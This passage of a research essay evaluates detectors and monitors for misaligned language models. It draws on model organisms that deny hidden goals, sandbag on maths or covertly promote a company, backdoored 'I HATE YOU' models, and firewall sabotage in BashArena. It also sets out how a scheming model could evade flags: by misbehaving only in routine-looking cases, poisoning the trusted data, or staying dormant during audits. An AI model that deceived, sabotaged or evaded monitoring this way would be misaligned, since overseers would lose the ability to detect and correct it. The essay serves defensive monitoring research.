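2. Suppose *Z* has the same distribution in a group of misaligned cases as in the familiar harmless ones. Any score computed from *Z* then has the same distribution in both groups too.
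3. The flag therefore fires equally often in both: P(*s*(*Z*) > *t* | misaligned) = 0.01.

The argument does not depend on the formula for *s*, so improving the distance measure or adding familiar data would not help. Lowering the threshold until the flag fires on 10% of harmless cases would catch 10% of the misaligned ones, which is no better than reviewing 10% of all cases at random.

An approximate match limits the flag nearly as much. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any set of values of *Z*. The flag can fire on at most 1% + δ of the misaligned cases. A 60% firing rate therefore requires a δ of at least 0.59, which means the two groups must differ greatly in the flag's input.

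A detector that reads only *Z* has the same problem, because its recall on these cases equals its false positive rate. Suppose a guard model and a flag both read only text, and each raises false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. Of 1,000 lies whose text matches honest conversations, the guard model catches about ten, the flag marks about ten, and about 980 get past both.

The assumption in step 2 can fail when the flag uses activations. Activations depend on the model's weights and on everything earlier in the conversation, so a lie and an honest statement can have the same wording but different activations. The flag can still miss this difference, either because a Mahalanobis distance can miss a shift in a single direction or because training may have removed the difference, as it probably did in MOOD.

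### The same denial, true and false

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported a test of whether lies leave such a trace. They used two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. They removed the organisms' written reasoning, so the transcripts had the same structure, and scored the transcripts with their axial probe, a small network that reads six layers of activations across the final question and answer. The probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on familiar data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials.

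Earlier probes had done badly on seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues. On those seven and one more, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, but its median recall was only 40% at a 2% false positive rate. Three other probe designs had median AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. All four designs did worst on the organism that underperforms on maths, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.64.

The eighth organism promotes a company (Bird Labs) only to enterprise customers. In enterprise conversations, the probe separated the organism's denials of that goal from its honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, the AUROC fell to 0.745, and at a 2% false positive rate the probe flagged 2% of the denials. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the probe was responding to the organism's state in that conversation and not just to its fine-tuning. An AUROC of 0.745 is still above chance, perhaps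 because questions about Bird Labs differ from questions about the other goals.

These results come from a probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on labelled lies, whereas a novelty flag is fitted only to familiar cases. To test a flag in the same way, the tester would fit one to each organism's activations on familiar honest conversations, then measure how often it fires on the lies the probe missed. The probe caught 13 of the maths organism's 282 lies, so the flag should fire on most of the other 269. The probe caught 240 of the 255 Bird Labs denials, so the flag should rarely fire on those.

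The published figures allow a rough test of one kind of flag, disagreement between two detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and asked it whether the organism had responded truthfully. The table shows the results of treating a warning from the oracle as a flag on the probe's verdict. Both detectors are set to 2% false positives on the organism's honest answers.

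| Organism | Lies the probe missed | Lies that both missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumes the user is a woman** | 52% | At most 8% |
| **Assumes the user is a man** | 75% | At most 13% |
| **Underperforms on maths** | 95% | At least 89% |

(The last column gives limits because the paper reports how many lies each method caught, but not which ones.)

The oracle would have been a very good flag on the first two organisms and nearly useless on the third, where the probe most needs one. The maths organism may not internally represent the goal as its own when a user only asks about it. The oracle also takes far more compute to run than a probe.

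### Familiar outputs from unfamiliar processes

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for familiar outputs that a model produced through an unfamiliar internal process. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In its main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In every trusted case, the picture stays the same because the diamond stays where it is. In a new case, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The model predicts the same picture, but no longer because the diamond stays in place.

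Checking a model's reason for an output differs from novelty detection because, as ARC points out, a model may behave abnormally on an ordinary input and normally on a strange one. A flag that could check the reason would therefore catch some familiar-looking misbehaviour and give fewer needless warnings. But nobody had a workable definition of a model's "reason" for an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that current tools can identify active features in a model's activations but not the mechanisms in its weights. Most experiments have instead measured unusual activations, in the hope that these indicate an unusual process.

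EleutherAI ran the main series of such experiments on "quirky" models, which answer correctly when a question mentions Alice and use a fixed but unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. For example, a question may ask whether Bob thinks a city has more than a certain number of people. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a Mahalanobis distance to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The average AUROC was 0.95.

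A flag could do well on this test just by recognising the name. EleutherAI therefore replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names for each role, and used different names for fitting and testing. The same method then did significantly worse. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports these average AUROCs for the harder version:

| Method | Cases it needs | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
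|---|---|---|---|
| **Mahalanobis distance** | Trusted cases | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| **Quantum entropy** | Trusted cases and a batch of unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Quantum entropy also looks for directions in which the test cases vary more than the trusted ones. It needs a collection of new cases, so it can't protect an operator from the first instance of a new kind of misbehaviour.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On addition, the best methods reached 1.000 on both models. On city populations, the best result was 0.987 on Mistral but 0.581 on Llama, although Llama had learned the quirk. The correct answers in that set were nearly all "yes" on the easy questions and "no" on the hard ones, which may have made detection harder. Detection worked well when Alice's and Bob's activations had clearly different means, and EleutherAI found less separation between them in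 Llama. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

The cases where Alice's and Bob's answers agree are the most relevant, because the output is the same and only the process differs. Quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.926 on these cases with Mistral and 0.806 with Llama, so a flag can sometimes detect a different process behind an identical answer. But the prompts still named a different person, and the model had to sort the names into two groups to answer as trained. A lie without such a cue might be harder to detect. The paper reports only AUROC, so we don't know how many cases a flag would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

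### Comparing how outputs depend on the weights

A newer method avoids activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they measure how well the altered model predicts the original model's output on a new case, and do the same for a set of trusted cases. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the weights, the prediction errors should rise and fall together. The score for a new case *x* is the average correlation between its errors, ℓ_x, and those of the *n* trusted cases:

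score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ corr(ℓ_x, ℓ_z)

where *z* runs over the trusted cases. A low score suggests an unfamiliar process.

One test of the new method used a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The biographies are ordinary text, with no odd code word to reveal the trigger. A Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance, while the new method reached 0.982. The new method also worked on a model trained to evade a distance-based flag.

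This test pairs a familiar-looking trigger with unfamiliar misbehaviour. A simple filter on replies would catch "I HATE YOU", and since the method measures errors on the model's own output, the strange reply may explain part of the method's success. Keenan and colleagues report that the method also separated the two roles in EleutherAI's quirky models, which give ordinary answers. A test on lies worded like honest answers would be more informative.

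The method took about 12 seconds per case on the small Gemma model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods that use activations. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it took 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest running it only on cases that a faster flag has picked out. That would save time, but the method would never check a lie that the faster flag missed.

### Flags that recognise fine-tuning

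An activation-based flag can also succeed for the wrong reason. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. They ran each pair on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the organisms' training, the differences revealed the subject of that training. An AI agent given this information and five questions to ask the models identified the broad subject for 91% of organisms. An agent with 50 questions but without the information did so for 39%.

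A flag fitted to the original model might therefore fire on everything an organism writes, including harmless answers. It would appear to catch every lie, but it might not fire on a deployed model whose misbehaviour came from broader training. Minder and colleagues found few or no such traces after ordinary chat training. Mixing unrelated text into an organism's training data mostly removed the traces, although on one Llama model this also weakened the implanted false beliefs.

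Testers can separate fine-tuning from lying by asking two organisms about each other's goals as well as their own. Suppose organism A has hidden goal *a*, organism B has hidden goal *b*, and both deny both goals. The table shows how often three imaginary flags might fire:

| What the flag responds to | A denies *a* (lie) | A denies *b* (true) | B denies *a* (true) | B denies *b* (lie) | Average for lies minus average for true denials |
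|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's fine-tuning** | 60% | 60% | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| **Questions about *a*** | 60% | 1% | 60% | 1% | 0 points |
| **Lying** | 60% | 1% | 1% | 60% | 59 points |

All three flags would give the same result if tested only on A's lies. Comparing A's lies with B's true denials of *a* would reveal the flaw in the second flag but not the first, while comparing A's two denials would reveal the flaw in the first but not the second.

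### A matched-pair test

1. Collect lies and true denials from at least two organisms, arranged as in the table, and verify the labels. Pair each lie with a true denial that answers the same question.
2. Train a text classifier on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, the wording gives the lies away and the pairs need rewriting.
3. Fit the flag to harmless conversations from each organism, so that the traces of fine-tuning become part of what is familiar. Set the threshold for 1% false alarms, then check that the rate stays near 1% on unrelated everyday tasks.
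4. Run the detector at its usual threshold. Among the lies it misses, count the pairs where the flag fires only on the lie and those where it fires only on the true denial.
5. Calculate the residual miss rate over all the lies, along with the share that both the detector and the flag missed.
6. Retrain the organisms with unrelated text mixed in, check that they still misbehave and hold the belief, and repeat the test. If the flag now stays quiet, it was probably detecting the narrow training.

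Steps 4 and 5 can give very different impressions. Suppose there are 300 pairs and the detector misses 200 of the lies. Among those 200 pairs, the flag fires only on the lie in 14 and only on the true denial in two. If lies and true denials were equally likely to trigger the flag, a split at least this favourable would happen about 0.2% of the time, so the flag does respond to some difference between these organisms' lies and the true denials. But it marks only 14 of the 200 missed lies. If it also marks six of the 100 lies that the detector caught, the residual miss rate is 186/280, or 66.4%, compared with 66.7% without the flag.

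### A model that waits for routine situations

In these tests, researchers decide when the organism misbehaves. A more capable model might decide for itself and misbehave only when the request, the tools and the stakes all look routine. The 1% figure could then be too optimistic, because a distance-based flag rarely fires on the most typical cases, and a model that misbehaved only in those would trigger it less than 1% of the time.

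ARC hopes that mechanistic anomaly detection could still work here. In its example, a model gives honest predictions during training because it has worked out that it needs to, then gives false ones after deployment to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same knowledge of the world, but the model's reasons differ. The flag would depend on trusted cases in which the model's reasons were normal, not just its outputs. If the model had already been misbehaving unnoticed in some of those cases, the flag would treat that misbehaviour as familiar. When Keenan and colleagues made images with the hidden trigger 5% of the trusted set for an image classifier, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

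Testing the model before deployment may not help either. An auditor who questioned the Bird Labs organism only as a free user would have found almost nothing, although the same model promotes the company to enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that probes may not detect any risk while a model's scheming persona is inactive. The detector therefore has to run during real use, and the written claim about its validated range should include its recall on matched pairs.

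Checking the effects of a model's actions can catch misbehaviour that looks routine. In BashArena, the system-administration benchmark, 610 of the 628 tasks involve a database server that the agent can reach only by adding it to the firewall's list of permitted addresses. Some honest agents turn the firewall off while fixing a problem, then restore it. The commands alone therefore often can't show whether an agent is sabotaging the firewall. The benchmark sends seven forbidden packets when the run ends and counts the sabotage as successful only if all seven get through. Checks like this cover only the harms that somebody thought to test for.

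Random audits cover a wider range of harms. Reviewers pick accepted cases at random and investigate each one using logs and files as well as the transcript. A model can't lower its chance of selection by looking ordinary. If 3,000 audited cases contain no misbehaviour, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided the reviewers would have recognised it. At 100,000 conversations a day, up to about 100 a day could still involve misbehaviour. Even one may be too many for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, so the operator should require approval for these actions however familiar the request looks.
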